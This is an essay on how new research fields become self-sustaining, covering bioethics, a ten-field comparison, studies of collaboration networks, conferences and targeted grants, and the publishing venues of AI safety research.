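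Medical schools changed just as quickly. In a 1972 survey of 102 American schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen offered no instruction in it, and 56 said they touched on it in related courses such as legal medicine. By 1984, 84% required a course in medical ethics or bioethics during the first two years. The new teachers needed a textbook, and Beauchamp and Childress's had hardly any competition because schools had not required the subject before.

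The accrediting bodies mostly confirmed changes that were already under way. Hospital committees were common by 1985, three years before the 1988 standard, and most medical schools had a required course by 1984, 14 years before their national association made ethics a learning goal. The earlier commissions and court rulings are more plausible causes of the first committees and courses, although none of them required medical schools to teach ethics.

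### Did American doctors leave a vacuum?

Doctors in Europe had the same new treatments but kept more control. The philosopher and historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, blames the American Medical Association (AMA) for the difference. From 1903 to the 1970s, the association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. When judges and officials wanted an authoritative answer, organised medicine could not give one, so they turned to outsiders.

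Baker contrasts this with the Netherlands and Britain. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists any major role. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients, and little public debate followed.

The comparison with Britain shows that medical technology alone cannot explain the difference. It is weaker evidence that the AMA's silence was the cause, because the countries differed in other ways. American bioethicists had the support of wealthy foundations, and American courts took up questions that a national health service could settle in private. Covert rationing in Britain shows that doctors and officials had kept control, but it does not show that the public accepted their moral authority to make those decisions, because the decisions were hidden from them.

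The timing is also difficult to explain, because the vacuum Baker describes opened in 1903, more than sixty years before anybody filled it. The profession's silence may have made it easier for outsiders to gain authority, but the need for them and the money for their salaries had to come from elsewhere. European doctors also did not keep outsiders away everywhere. In 1982 the British government asked a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to chair its inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research.

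A stronger test would be to look for countries where doctors spoke with authority and bioethics flourished anyway, or where they stayed silent and nobody replaced them. Baker's argument still explains well why American officials looked outside medicine, but the money and the two centres better explain why they found bioethicists there.

### Working for the people they judge

The chemical laws created demand for measurements, because a company with a new product needed new results. It could buy these from a commercial laboratory, which used the method the regulator specified. In bioethics, hospital committees and required courses created demand for people. Once a medical school had to teach ethics, it had a reason to employ a bioethicist regardless of what the Rockefeller or Kennedy foundations did next, much as computer science degrees kept AI researchers employed. Bioethicists could also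 largely decide what a committee or course should contain, because the rules specified little about it.

A bioethicist who works for a medical school or sits on a hospital's committee may have to criticise colleagues or an employer. Critics have long complained that bioethicists have grown too close to the institutions they judge. The physician and philosopher Carl Elliott, for example, has objected to bioethicists taking money from drug companies.

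There is some evidence that the first bioethicists were independent. They were generally more cautious than doctors about new treatments, and they annoyed many doctors. Scientists and doctors who testified at early Senate hearings tended to play down the need for more ethical analysis. Muehlhauser notes that bioethicists now hold a wider range of views and that many are explicitly utilitarian, judging actions by their consequences, which is closer to the approach doctors took from the start. This change could reflect the influence of bioethicists' employers, or just more philosophers with different opinions joining the field.

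Genetic toxicologists accepted a similar risk more deliberately. In 1974, EMS members elected two scientists from for-profit companies to the society's executive, two years before Congress passed the law regulating such companies' products. By 2003 a genetics centre at NIEHS was promising both to identify toxic substances and to help prevent "needless and expensive over-regulation". Better tests can serve both aims, since a reliable result may show that a chemical is safe or that it is harmful. But a company has no reason to pay for studies of a product's effects on later generations once the product has passed.

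## What ten technology fields had in common

Bioethics had wealthy patrons, helpful court rulings and a textbook with almost no competitors, but its history alone cannot show which of these it needed. Comparing many fields is one way to find out. In 2021 Snodin and Kinniment published a comparison of ten technology fields, which is also the source of their definition of a self-sustaining field. They recorded 29 features of each field year by year and judged when, if ever, it was established, meaning when it first became self-sustaining.

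### Twenty-nine yes-or-no questions

Snodin and Kinniment chose fields with a clear technical goal and much academic research, and preferred large and fairly recent ones. They judged that eight of the ten became self-sustaining. The table gives the years and the main event behind the choice of each year, taken from their notes on each field.

| Field | Year established | Event behind the choice |
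|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion reactor programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government publicly asked for research proposals |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published two working circuits in one issue |
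| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | The National Nanotechnology Initiative began |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid the severe inflammation that injected RNA caused |
| Clean meat | 2013 | A prototype burger was unveiled in public |

The two fields that never became established are atomically precise manufacturing, which was Drexler's programme, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a plan to treat ageing by repairing the damage it does to the body.

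After a literature review, Snodin and Kinniment listed 29 factors that they thought might help a field to develop. For most fields they marked each factor as on or off in every year from 1920 to 2020, though the AI record stops in 1974. Six of the definitions matter most for the results:

- *Risk-tolerant funding*: the area receives more than $1 million a year in total, in 1990 dollars (about $2 million in 2021), from funders who accept that the work may well fail.
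- *Early prototypes exist*: somebody has built a physical device as a step towards the technology, and it does at least part of what the finished version should do. A fusion reactor that produces far too few reactions to generate power would count.
- *Well-connected networks*: roughly five or more researchers interested in the area are in fairly regular contact.
- *High perceived impact*: scientists, policy-makers or the public think the technology could change a great deal.
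- *No scientific pushback*: people in the area report neither prestigious critics nor general resistance from established scientists, at the time or afterwards.
- *Government importance*: government documents discuss the technology and its possible impact, or governments fund research programmes on it.

They also recorded each field's origin year, when someone first deliberately worked on the technology. For DNA nanotechnology, this was 1982, when Ned Seeman published a paper on DNA lattices.

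Snodin and Kinniment had hoped to use an objective measure to determine when each field became established. They considered funding, patents, word frequencies in books and numbers of papers. Paper counts looked the most promising, but searches returned many irrelevant papers and probably missed early ones written before a field's vocabulary had settled. They could not find a rule they trusted, so they used their own judgement.

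### What came before establishment

The number of factors present in a field in a given year was closely related to whether the field was self-sustaining. A field with about 13 factors was very unlikely to be self-sustaining, and one with about 19 was very likely to be. Snodin treats this relationship mainly as a check on the data, since people can look at a field directly to see whether it is self-sustaining.

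Predicting when a field will become established is harder. Snodin tentatively suggests that a field with fewer than 13 factors is unlikely to become established in the following year, and that one with more than 20 may well do so, unless its count has already been high for a long time. The dataset covers hundreds of years of field history but only eight moments of establishment, so the second estimate is much less certain than the relationship in the previous paragraph.

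Some factors were missing from most fields twenty years before establishment but present in at least six of the eight by the time the field was established. Risk-tolerant funding became available, researchers formed networks, and somebody produced practical designs and early prototypes. Often there was a key paper, a sense that progress was possible and would matter, and a wealthy or powerful person who wanted the technology. In five of the eight fields, new ways of making things had appeared roughly 10 to 25 years before establishment. Theoretical work done out of pure interest began even earlier.

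Snodin checked whether this pattern could be luck. On average, a factor first appeared between a field's origin and its establishment about 44% of the time. If every factor had that chance in every field, the expected number of factors first appearing in that period would be about 0.04 in all eight fields (29 × 0.44⁸) and about 0.4 in seven. Early prototypes first appeared then in all eight fields, and risk-tolerant funding, well-connected networks and practical designs each did in seven.

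Funding was strongly correlated with designs, prototypes and practical work. The order in which they appeared varied from field to field, so the dates do not support the conclusion that funding comes first and prototypes follow.

More surprisingly, many fields became established without a prestigious advocate, international competition, commercial products or general public awareness of the technology. Several lacked what Snodin and Kinniment call intuitive appeal, meaning that someone with today's knowledge could easily have excited people at the time by explaining the idea. Not all of the fields were important to governments. All of these factors might still help. Snodin suspects that some are rare because they are hard to achieve, and commercial products were a useful predictor in a separate statistical analysis.

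The fields also differed in what drove them. Military or strategic interest helped start AI, fusion and quantum computing, which had the most distant goals. In fusion, a false report of success in 1951 led several countries to believe a race had begun, and they increased their spending. Smaller fields depended more on stubborn individuals. Work on RNA vaccines stalled in the mid-1990s after the treatment caused deadly side effects in animals, and two scientists spent about a decade solving the problem while most others thought the field was a dead end.

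### How long it took

The eight fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from origin to establishment, with a median of 18. Genetic circuits were the quickest and clean meat the slowest. When a reader questioned the comparison, Snodin explained that they dated clean meat from the 1950s because they believed the Dutchman Willem van Eelen was already working on it then. A later start would shorten clean meat's time, but the median would stay at 18 for any starting year up to 1994.

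These eight times leave out the two fields that were still waiting, after 31 and 40 years. Ignoring them would make establishment look quicker than it is, because slow fields are the most likely to be unfinished. Snodin therefore used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It keeps each field in the calculation for as long as its record lasts:

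1. One of the ten fields became established after 5 years, which left 90% not yet established.
2. Four more had done so by 19 years, which left 50%, and another two at 26 years left 30%.
3. The two unfinished records end at 31 and 40 years, so from then on only clean meat remains in the calculation.
4. When clean meat became established at 63 years, the estimate fell to zero.

The method gives an average wait of 31 years, compared with 23.5 for the eight established fields alone. It also implies that every field succeeds within 63 years, though Snodin warns against taking this literally. The estimator assumes that a field whose record breaks off has the same prospects as others that have waited as long. At 40 years, the only other such field is clean meat, which succeeded, and its success is very weak evidence about whether anyone will ever build Drexler's machines.

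### The two fields that were never established

Both of these fields have had risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, and some of the successful fields also had it for over ten years before they became established, so funding at this level is not sufficient. It looks necessary, because all eight successful fields had it before establishment, but this is nearly true by definition. A field can hardly attract the funds it needs from several sources while receiving less than $1 million a year from people willing to risk failure. Snodin says the same of well-connected networks and available researchers, and thinks the time between these factors and establishment is more informative than their presence.

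In most other respects, the two fields in 2020 looked fairly similar to the eight successful fields when those became established. But neither had an early prototype and both faced pushback from mainstream scientists, while none of the eight had either problem at that stage. Snodin takes this as weak evidence that both factors matter.

Very ambitious goals might instead cause both problems, since a distant technology is hard to prototype and easy to criticise. Pushback may also result partly from prominence. It tended to appear when other factors did, perhaps because scientists do not attack obscure fields. The same factor could help one field and harm another. Seeman's persistence built DNA nanotechnology, but Snodin and Kinniment suspect that a similarly "dogged champion" did SENS more harm than good.

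The larger problem is that the sample includes only two failures. Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then stopped, and they think they chose these two because of their own contact with futurists and the effective altruism movement, where both ideas are well known. They also wrote notes on reusable spaceflight, where most early attempts were never completed, but did not use the case. A field that faded quietly when its one senior researcher retired would leave little trace online and would probably have no famous critics or champion.

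### Problems with the coding

Kinniment recorded the factors and chose the year of establishment for eight fields, and Snodin did both for DNA nanotechnology and atomically precise manufacturing. Several years usually seemed reasonable for a field, so they might have leaned towards one in which several factors became present.

Their reasons for the dates show how this could affect the results. Kinniment dated clean meat to the unveiling of a prototype and solid-state batteries to the first fully solid lithium cells. Both fields then count as evidence that prototypes exist by the time a field is established, but choosing the dates this way almost guarantees that result. Snodin's calculation about luck does not remove this problem, because it rules out random noise but not a consistent habit in how the coder chose dates.

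Snodin looked for such a habit by testing how well the number of factors in one year identified the year of establishment, using counts from up to 30 years before or after it. The fit jumped for counts from the year of establishment itself. Real breakthroughs such as Shor's algorithm could produce this jump, but Snodin still found it "a bit suspicious" and avoided results that depended heavily on exact dates. Apart from the jump, the fit was best for counts taken about five years after establishment, so many of the factors may be consequences of a field's success.

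The curve relating the number of factors to establishment also kept much the same shape when Snodin dropped three fields at random, resampled the ten, or shifted the dates randomly, typically by about three years. These checks all reuse the original judgements, so a better one would be for somebody else to code the same fields without knowing the dates Snodin and Kinniment chose.

The research was also quick, usually taking 10 to 20 hours per field, and only five or six for two fields the researchers already knew. They relied mostly on Wikipedia and web searches that led them to papers and books. They often marked a factor as absent if they found no evidence for it, so well-documented fields such as fusion probably have too many factors marked as present compared with the others. This most weakens the list of unnecessary factors, because a field that seems to have lacked an advocate may have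 had one the researchers didn't find. Snodin doubts that the effect is large.

### Whether AI was established in 1956

Kinniment's choice of 1956 for AI assumes that researchers agreed on the field's main foundations and aims at the Dartmouth workshop. McCarthy, one of the organisers, recalls less agreement in *The Dartmouth Workshop*. He had hoped the participants would work together for two months, but they had their own research plans and "weren't much deflected from them". They came at different times, and Newell and Simon, the stars of the event, stayed only a few days. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, a report on the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, concludes that the participants did not agree on a general theory, a method or a choice of problems, and shared only the vision that computers could perform intelligent tasks.

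Snodin and Kinniment's own definition includes agreement on the main problems, which the workshop didn't achieve. The best argument for 1956 is McCarthy's view that the workshop's main result was the idea of AI as a branch of science, which by itself inspired many people to pursue it in their own ways.

Funding is a more serious objection. Prices rose nearly fivefold between 1956 and 1990, so the threshold for risk-tolerant funding was roughly $210,000 a year at the time of the workshop. The Rockefeller Foundation's $7,500 was about 4% of that. Air Force money for Newell and Simon, or government spending on machine translation, could have made up the difference, but that would mean the field already depended on government money. The National Research Council describes the work at Carnegie and MIT as modest before ARPA opened its computing office in 1962.

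Moving AI's date to 1962 would add six years to its time to establishment but would not change the overall results much. The median of the eight times would rise from 18 to at most 21, whichever of them is AI's. But strictly by the definition, 1962 is also too early, because AI then depended on ARPA for most of its money. Snodin concedes that the field may have stopped being self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000. If AI first became self-sustaining only when industry and civilian agencies could have replaced military funding, the right date might be decades later, and randomly shifting the dates by about three years does not test for an error that large.

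### Whether the obvious methods work

Snodin thinks the link between the number of factors and a field's establishment is slight evidence against the idea that one well-chosen intervention can establish a field. Muehlhauser's 2017 conclusion from histories of philanthropy is compatible with this. He found that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a young academic field, such as workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these "often work".

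Muehlhauser's typical example is American geriatrics, the medical care of old people. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants, worth $451 million, for geriatric research, training, new centres and teaching materials. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Muehlhauser thinks that many of these efforts worked well, that some disappointed, and that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. But geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the foundation turned to it in the early 1980s, so the case is better evidence that money can enlarge a specialty than that it can start one.

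Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled research on risks from advanced AI as it stood in 2016, and partly because good sources were available. People write more histories of fields that succeeded. His search for candidates included a published casebook's list of 100 of the "highest-achieving" foundation projects since 1900. Karnofsky (2012), in *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, had already found the casebook's usefulness "severely limited" by its lack of failures. He also thought it gave foundations credit too readily, for example by implying that the Rockefeller Foundation's population studies had slowed population growth, a slowdown that has stronger explanations.

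The claim that workshops and fellowships "often work" is about a proportion, which the histories of surviving fields can't establish. Suppose that funders paid for workshops and fellowships in 100 new fields and 20 of them lasted. The histories of those 20 would all include workshops and fellowships, but so would the survivors' histories if 90 had lasted. Even the true proportion would not show whether the funding helped, because some fields would have lasted without it. If 20 of every 100 similar fields survived with no such help, the funding would have made no difference to the survival rate.

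Muehlhauser included two slow-growing fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Snodin and Kinniment also studied the second, which they call atomically precise manufacturing. Their other failure, SENS, is like cryonics an attempt to escape death that most scientists consider far-fetched. Because the two studies cover only three failures between them, all of the same unusual kind, their agreement about scientific hostility does not count as independent confirmation.

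Better evidence would start from a list drawn up before the results were known, such as every new field in which a foundation or government agency paid for workshops or fellowships during one decade. Researchers would check what had happened to each field twenty years later, including those that left no journal, and compare them with similar fields whose researchers sought funding and did not receive it. Twenty years may be barely long enough, since three of Snodin and Kinniment's eight successes took longer.

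Muehlhauser comes closest to this kind of comparison in a case from outside science, the US conservative legal movement, where he relies on a history by Steven Teles. Conservative donors funded several projects at once. The law professor Henry Manne organised economics seminars for lawyers, which went very well, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. The first conservative public-interest law firms did badly. They were organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention favoured their own companies. In 1980 a report for one of the foundations described these weaknesses, and donors moved their money to organisations that were designed differently, including new law firms that won important Supreme Court cases.

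Here the donors and the cause stayed much the same while the methods varied, so the results provide some evidence about the methods. But this is only one movement, and it eventually succeeded. Its donors also had someone record what had gone wrong, which is rare. Karnofsky found that foundations publish very little of substance about whether their work had any effect, and Marvin Minsky complained at the Dartmouth anniversary that AI researchers published only their successes.

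## Measured effects of meetings, journals and grants

Snodin and Kinniment had to judge for themselves when each field became established. Other researchers have used records of papers and grants to answer narrower questions. Some have traced how co-authors connect as a field grows. Others have measured what happens when researchers miss a conference, meet strangers in their own university, see money offered for a new topic or lose a leading colleague. Unlike histories of single fields, these last studies have comparison groups, but nearly all of them concern established disciplines.

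### How scattered groups merge

A field's co-authorship network usually starts as small groups with no links between them. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) found that in successful fields these groups merge until most authors belong to one connected component, in which a chain of joint papers links any two authors. They tracked seven accepted fields, including string theory, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. They also tracked cold fusion, the discredited claim that nuclear fusion can happen at about room temperature.

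An earlier version of the study, by Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, gives a rule for how the number of links grows:

links = A × authors^α

A is a constant that differs between fields. If the power α is 1, links grow in proportion to authors, and the average researcher has the same number of co-authors however large the field becomes. If α is 1.2, doubling the authors multiplies the links by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. A field with 1,000 authors and 2,000 links would have about 4,600 links when it reached 2,000 authors, and the average researcher would have 4.6 co-authors instead of 4.

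The table lists the exponents Bettencourt and Kaiser estimated and the change each exponent implies in the average number of co-authors when a field doubles in size.

| Field | Power | Change when the field doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | +13% |
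| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | −1% |

As researchers gain co-authors, the groups begin to join up. Bettencourt and Kaiser compare this to percolation, in which random connections on a grid eventually produce one cluster that spans it. Once the average number of co-authors passes a threshold, a small further increase brings a large part of the field into the main component. The threshold differed between fields, but growth beyond it followed a similar curve. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) develops this into a general theory in which every field goes through the same kind of transition.

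Cold fusion attracted 1,637 authors, but its groups never merged. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of a solid experiment or concept that the groups could share. Quantum computing looked similar before 1994. The field grew slightly, but the average number of co-authors rose only after new quantum algorithms appeared.

A single failed field is weak evidence, especially when everybody knew it had failed. The powers also separate cold fusion from the accepted fields less clearly than the contrast suggests. Research on H5N1 influenza, which had 1,281 authors, scored 1.05 ± 0.03, while cold fusion scored 0.99 ± 0.02. A funder could hardly tell from these two numbers alone which subject was sound.

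Larger teams could also raise the power without bringing a field together, because a paper by three people creates three links and a paper by six creates fifteen. Team size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since theoretical physicists, who tend to work in small teams, had the highest powers.

Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral researchers do much to connect research groups, since they move every few years and write papers with each new group. Postdoctoral posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, which might explain the lower powers for prions and influenza. Bettencourt and Kaiser call this idea preliminary. If it is right, cold fusion's groups may have stayed apart partly because few universities would hire young people to work on it. Groups would then merge because their field had jobs to offer, and encouraging people to write papers together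 would not be enough to establish a field.

### Fifty topics in physics

Eight hand-picked fields are too few to establish a general pattern, so Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, identified fields by computer. They took about 189,000 papers on condensed matter physics, which mostly concerns solids and liquids, from a website where physicists post their work. A program sorted the papers into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without any information about their authors.

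In 22 topics, including quantum computing, separate groups first joined into long, thin chains, and links between distant researchers later turned the chains into a dense component. Another 17 topics had reached only the chain stage, and nine showed little sign of a large component. Networks built from randomly chosen papers looked very different, so the pattern is not simply a result of collecting enough papers.

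Some topics did not form a large component because of gaps in the data. Experimenters post fewer of their papers on the website, and ten experimental topics did form large components when Citron and Way used a fuller commercial database. They also warn that a well-established field may never form one if its research groups rarely work together.

The results depend heavily on how long a link between co-authors is counted. Earlier studies treated two people as permanently connected after one joint paper. When Citron and Way removed links that had not been renewed within a few years, many large components formed much more slowly or not at all. In quantum computing, the component stayed nearly the same with a five-year limit, so its researchers were still working together. In other topics, the component consisted largely of lapsed partnerships, which are poor evidence of an active community.

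Funding can also bring researchers into a subject without connecting them. *The influence of past research on the design of experiments* examines research on how nanoparticles interact with dissolved organic matter. The largest connected group contains only 8.9% of the researchers, compared with about half in synthetic biology and commonly 80% or more in other fields. The experiments do not need large teams or especially expensive equipment, and existing groups may have moved in from many disciplines as funding for nanoparticles grew.

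### Journals, triggers and forecasts

A new journal might help to connect a field by bringing together work that was scattered across several journals, so that the same readers see it. Sun, Kaur and colleagues (2013), in *Social dynamics of science*, found that some co-authorship networks became much more clustered when new journals appeared, forming tighter groups of people who work mainly with one another.

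Researchers usually start a journal when a community already wants one, so the timing does not show that the journals were responsible. *Machine Learning*, for example, appeared six years after its field's first workshop. A better test would compare fields that gained a journal with similar fields whose journal proposals publishers rejected.

Small, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Identifying emerging topics in science and technology*, looked for the events that set off new topics. Discoveries and events outside science played a part in about 60% of the topics, and government action was the most common outside event. Government action may have had more influence than the study found, because papers seldom mention why money became available. But the study's list of topics leaves out any that governments tried and failed to start. A topic is much smaller than a field, and many topics never acquire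 a conference or a journal.

Forecasting growth is difficult even over a few years. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, tried to predict which research communities would grow by at least 10% a year over the next three years. They scored about 0.25 out of a possible 1. The score is the number of correct predictions of growth divided by the total number of communities that were predicted to grow that fast or did so without being predicted. For example, a forecast that named 100 communities, 40 of them correctly, and missed 60 others would score 40 / (100 + 60), or 0.25.

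The method works best three to four years ahead. Over shorter periods, too many of the papers are already on their way to publication, and after about five years the communities have changed too much. The successful fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied took a median of 18 years to become established. The forecast also needs a reasonable number of existing papers, but funders often have to decide whether to pay for a first workshop when only a few exist.

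### A conference lost to a hurricane

Conference-goers collaborate with one another, but they might have done so without the conference. Hurricane Isaac made a fairer comparison possible when it led the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to begin on 30 August 2012. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, could identify who had been due to attend.

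Campos and her colleagues used the programmes for 2009 to 2012 to compare the association's meetings with those of the Midwest Political Science Association, which holds a very similar conference each April. The sample contained 17,467 academics and about 86 million possible pairs. Two people counted as collaborators if they later posted a working paper or published an article together. The researchers left out pairs who had already written a paper for the conference together.

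The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. In a simpler count of pairs, there were 76 fewer collaborations than expected, which Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports as 548 joint papers instead of 624.

The loss was clear only for people at different institutions, whose chance of working together fell by 17 to 25%. Colleagues at the same university could meet without a conference. Campos and her colleagues also found that meetings that went ahead made networks less clustered, because people found co-authors outside their existing circle, and scattered groups need such links to merge.

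The participants did not publish detectably fewer papers after the cancellation. They may have found other co-authors, though the evidence is weak. These partnerships may have been less well matched, since joint articles by people who missed the meeting appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average. The conference had a clearer effect on who worked together than on how much they published.

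In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020) used the same cancellation to study 29,142 papers. They estimated that presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

Political scientists had another large conference and many journals, so missing one meeting did them fairly little harm. A new field with a single annual workshop might suffer much more from a cancellation, or less if its members still form an invisible college and would meet anyway. The hurricane removed only one meeting from a long series, so its effects can't be used to estimate what happens to a field that never has a conference.

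### Ninety minutes in the same room

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues decided at random which scientists met each other. In November 2011, Harvard offered its life scientists up to $800,000 for projects that used advanced medical imaging to meet clinical needs. Such projects require people who understand the imaging and people who understand the disease. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012.

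The organisers assigned the 402 participants at random to 12 rooms. For 45 minutes, half of those in each room stood beside posters describing their ideas while the others walked around and talked to them. The two halves then changed places. All participants later received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find one another.

Of the pairs who had been in the same room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had been in different rooms, an increase of 75%. The effect was especially strong for people in the same clinical area. Overall, sharing a room for a single evening had about a third as large an effect as working in the same hospital.

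The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost no effect to more than a doubling. Roughly 6,500 pairs shared a room, across 12 rooms of about 33 people, so the increase amounts to only about eight extra pairs applying together. The applications were also due only a few weeks later, and some applicants who did not get the money may never have worked together.

Boudreau and colleagues think partners should be easy to find at Harvard, since the participants worked in the same area and could search an online directory of colleagues. They take the result as a sign that lack of information prevents many useful collaborations. This problem is probably worse in new fields while their members are scattered across disciplines that hold separate conferences. But the Harvard participants had a strong reason to find a partner, because every grant application needed at least two people. Introductions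 might achieve much less without a grant to apply for.

Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018), in *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*, designed a trial at the University of Florida to test whether a new link between two researchers helps the rest of their research community, which neither the hurricane nor the Harvard experiment shows. They mapped who had shared papers or grants between 2013 and 2015, paired similar communities and chose one from each pair at random. In the chosen community, they offered money to two researchers who had not collaborated in the past three years and whose partnership would most shorten the chains of collaborators between members. A foundation could test workshops in young fields in the same way, if it could find enough similar fields to pair.

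### The price of changing subject

The Harvard organisers helped people find partners for work close to what they already did. Persuading established scientists to take up a different subject is much more expensive. Myers (2020) studied how biomedical researchers respond when the US National Institutes of Health sets aside money for a particular topic. *The Elasticity of Science* covers 453 such offers from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. Myers measured how closely each offer matched a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied.

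Scientists responded to bigger grant budgets, but much less strongly than to a close match between a grant's topic and their own work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimates that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which he considers a small difference, takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. In the published abstract, he no longer gives this figure and says only that a small change requires a substantial amount of money. He adds that targeted grants may still be worth the cost, because more productive scientists pursue them.

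Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, knew of no grant that simply let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders nearly always expect research and papers, so scientists new to a subject have to produce results while still learning it. This may keep some scientists on topics that are easy to fund but less useful to society.

A new field is likely to be further from most scientists' past work than the topic of a typical funding offer from the National Institutes of Health. The results therefore support recruiting from neighbouring subjects, as the founders of genetic toxicology did when they recruited radiation geneticists. Recruiting students, as the iGEM competition did for synthetic biology, also makes the move easier because students have little earlier work to abandon.

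The price itself probably does not apply to other subjects. Myers studied people with laboratories, staff and equipment suited to their existing work. A theorist has less to replace, which may help explain why Shor's algorithm drew in outsiders so quickly.

### When a leading scientist dies

A field that depends on one person should suffer when that person dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used the content of papers to define 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

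After a scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Grants from the National Institutes of Health followed much the same pattern.

The subfields did not shrink overall, because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death. Total output rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. These subfields look self-sustaining by Snodin and Kinniment's definition, at least in the sense that they did not rely on their most prominent member.

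Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the dead scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. They think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. But the scientist's surviving collaborators could still discourage newcomers. Fewer outsiders arrived where these collaborators worked closely together or had control over funding or publication. This resembles Fleck's account of the early AI centres, although the evidence for these barriers is weaker than the evidence for the main result.

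"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" cautions against applying its findings outside the life sciences, which have moderately sized laboratories, many small subfields and a large public funder. Very young fields also differ because the founder's collaborators may write most of the papers. If collaborators wrote 80% of them and everyone responded to the founder's death as life scientists did to the death of a leading researcher, total output would fall by about 15%. It could fall much further if no outsiders entered the field, and Ned Seeman's long isolation in DNA nanotechnology suggests there may be few of them.

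## How AI safety research is published and reviewed

AI safety research has no long-established journal and no society like the cryptographers' IACR. Much of the early work on AI alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, appeared on web forums, partly because it had few sympathetic readers in universities. Alignment researchers therefore wrote mainly for one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the first organisation in the field, about 25 years ago, but most academics dismissed the subject until recently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they considered it "very fringe".

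### A forum instead of a journal

In October 2018 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers used, launched the AI Alignment Forum. The founders said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they now thought an online forum could provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

The forum began with 50 to 100 members. They worked at MIRI, university centres in Oxford and Berkeley, or companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, or collaborated with people who did. Only members could post directly, but everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. Members could promote good contributions from LessWrong to the forum. The forum was much like the invisible college that Price described, except that outsiders could read the discussion.

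Before the launch, 34 of the people invited to test the site predicted they would write a combined total of about one post and three comments a day. The forum became busier than that. By the time it was nearly three years old, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and eight comments a day, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a guide for newcomers.

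Posts received four or five comments on average, but readers can tell little from that average about whether anybody checked the argument carefully. One regular contributor complained that posts rarely got feedback as deep as a journal's review. The detailed criticism took place in private Google documents, so readers could not tell which posts had received it.

### The proposal of 2021

A Journal of AI Alignment was proposed in 2021. Some of the community's best-known papers had been hard to place in any existing venue. One, "Logical Induction", is about how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Another, "Risks from Learned Optimization", is about whether a trained system might develop goals of its own. The journal would have an editor from each of the large alignment groups and publish reviews under the reviewers' names. Authors would have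 to explain how their work helped to align AI and separately describe any danger in publishing it.

Several commenters on the proposal thought it was a bad idea, or at least premature. One argued that a separate journal would cut the field off further from mainstream AI, and that it would harm careers because universities give little credit for papers in narrow journals. Another had heard safety researchers dismiss papers just for appearing in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence.

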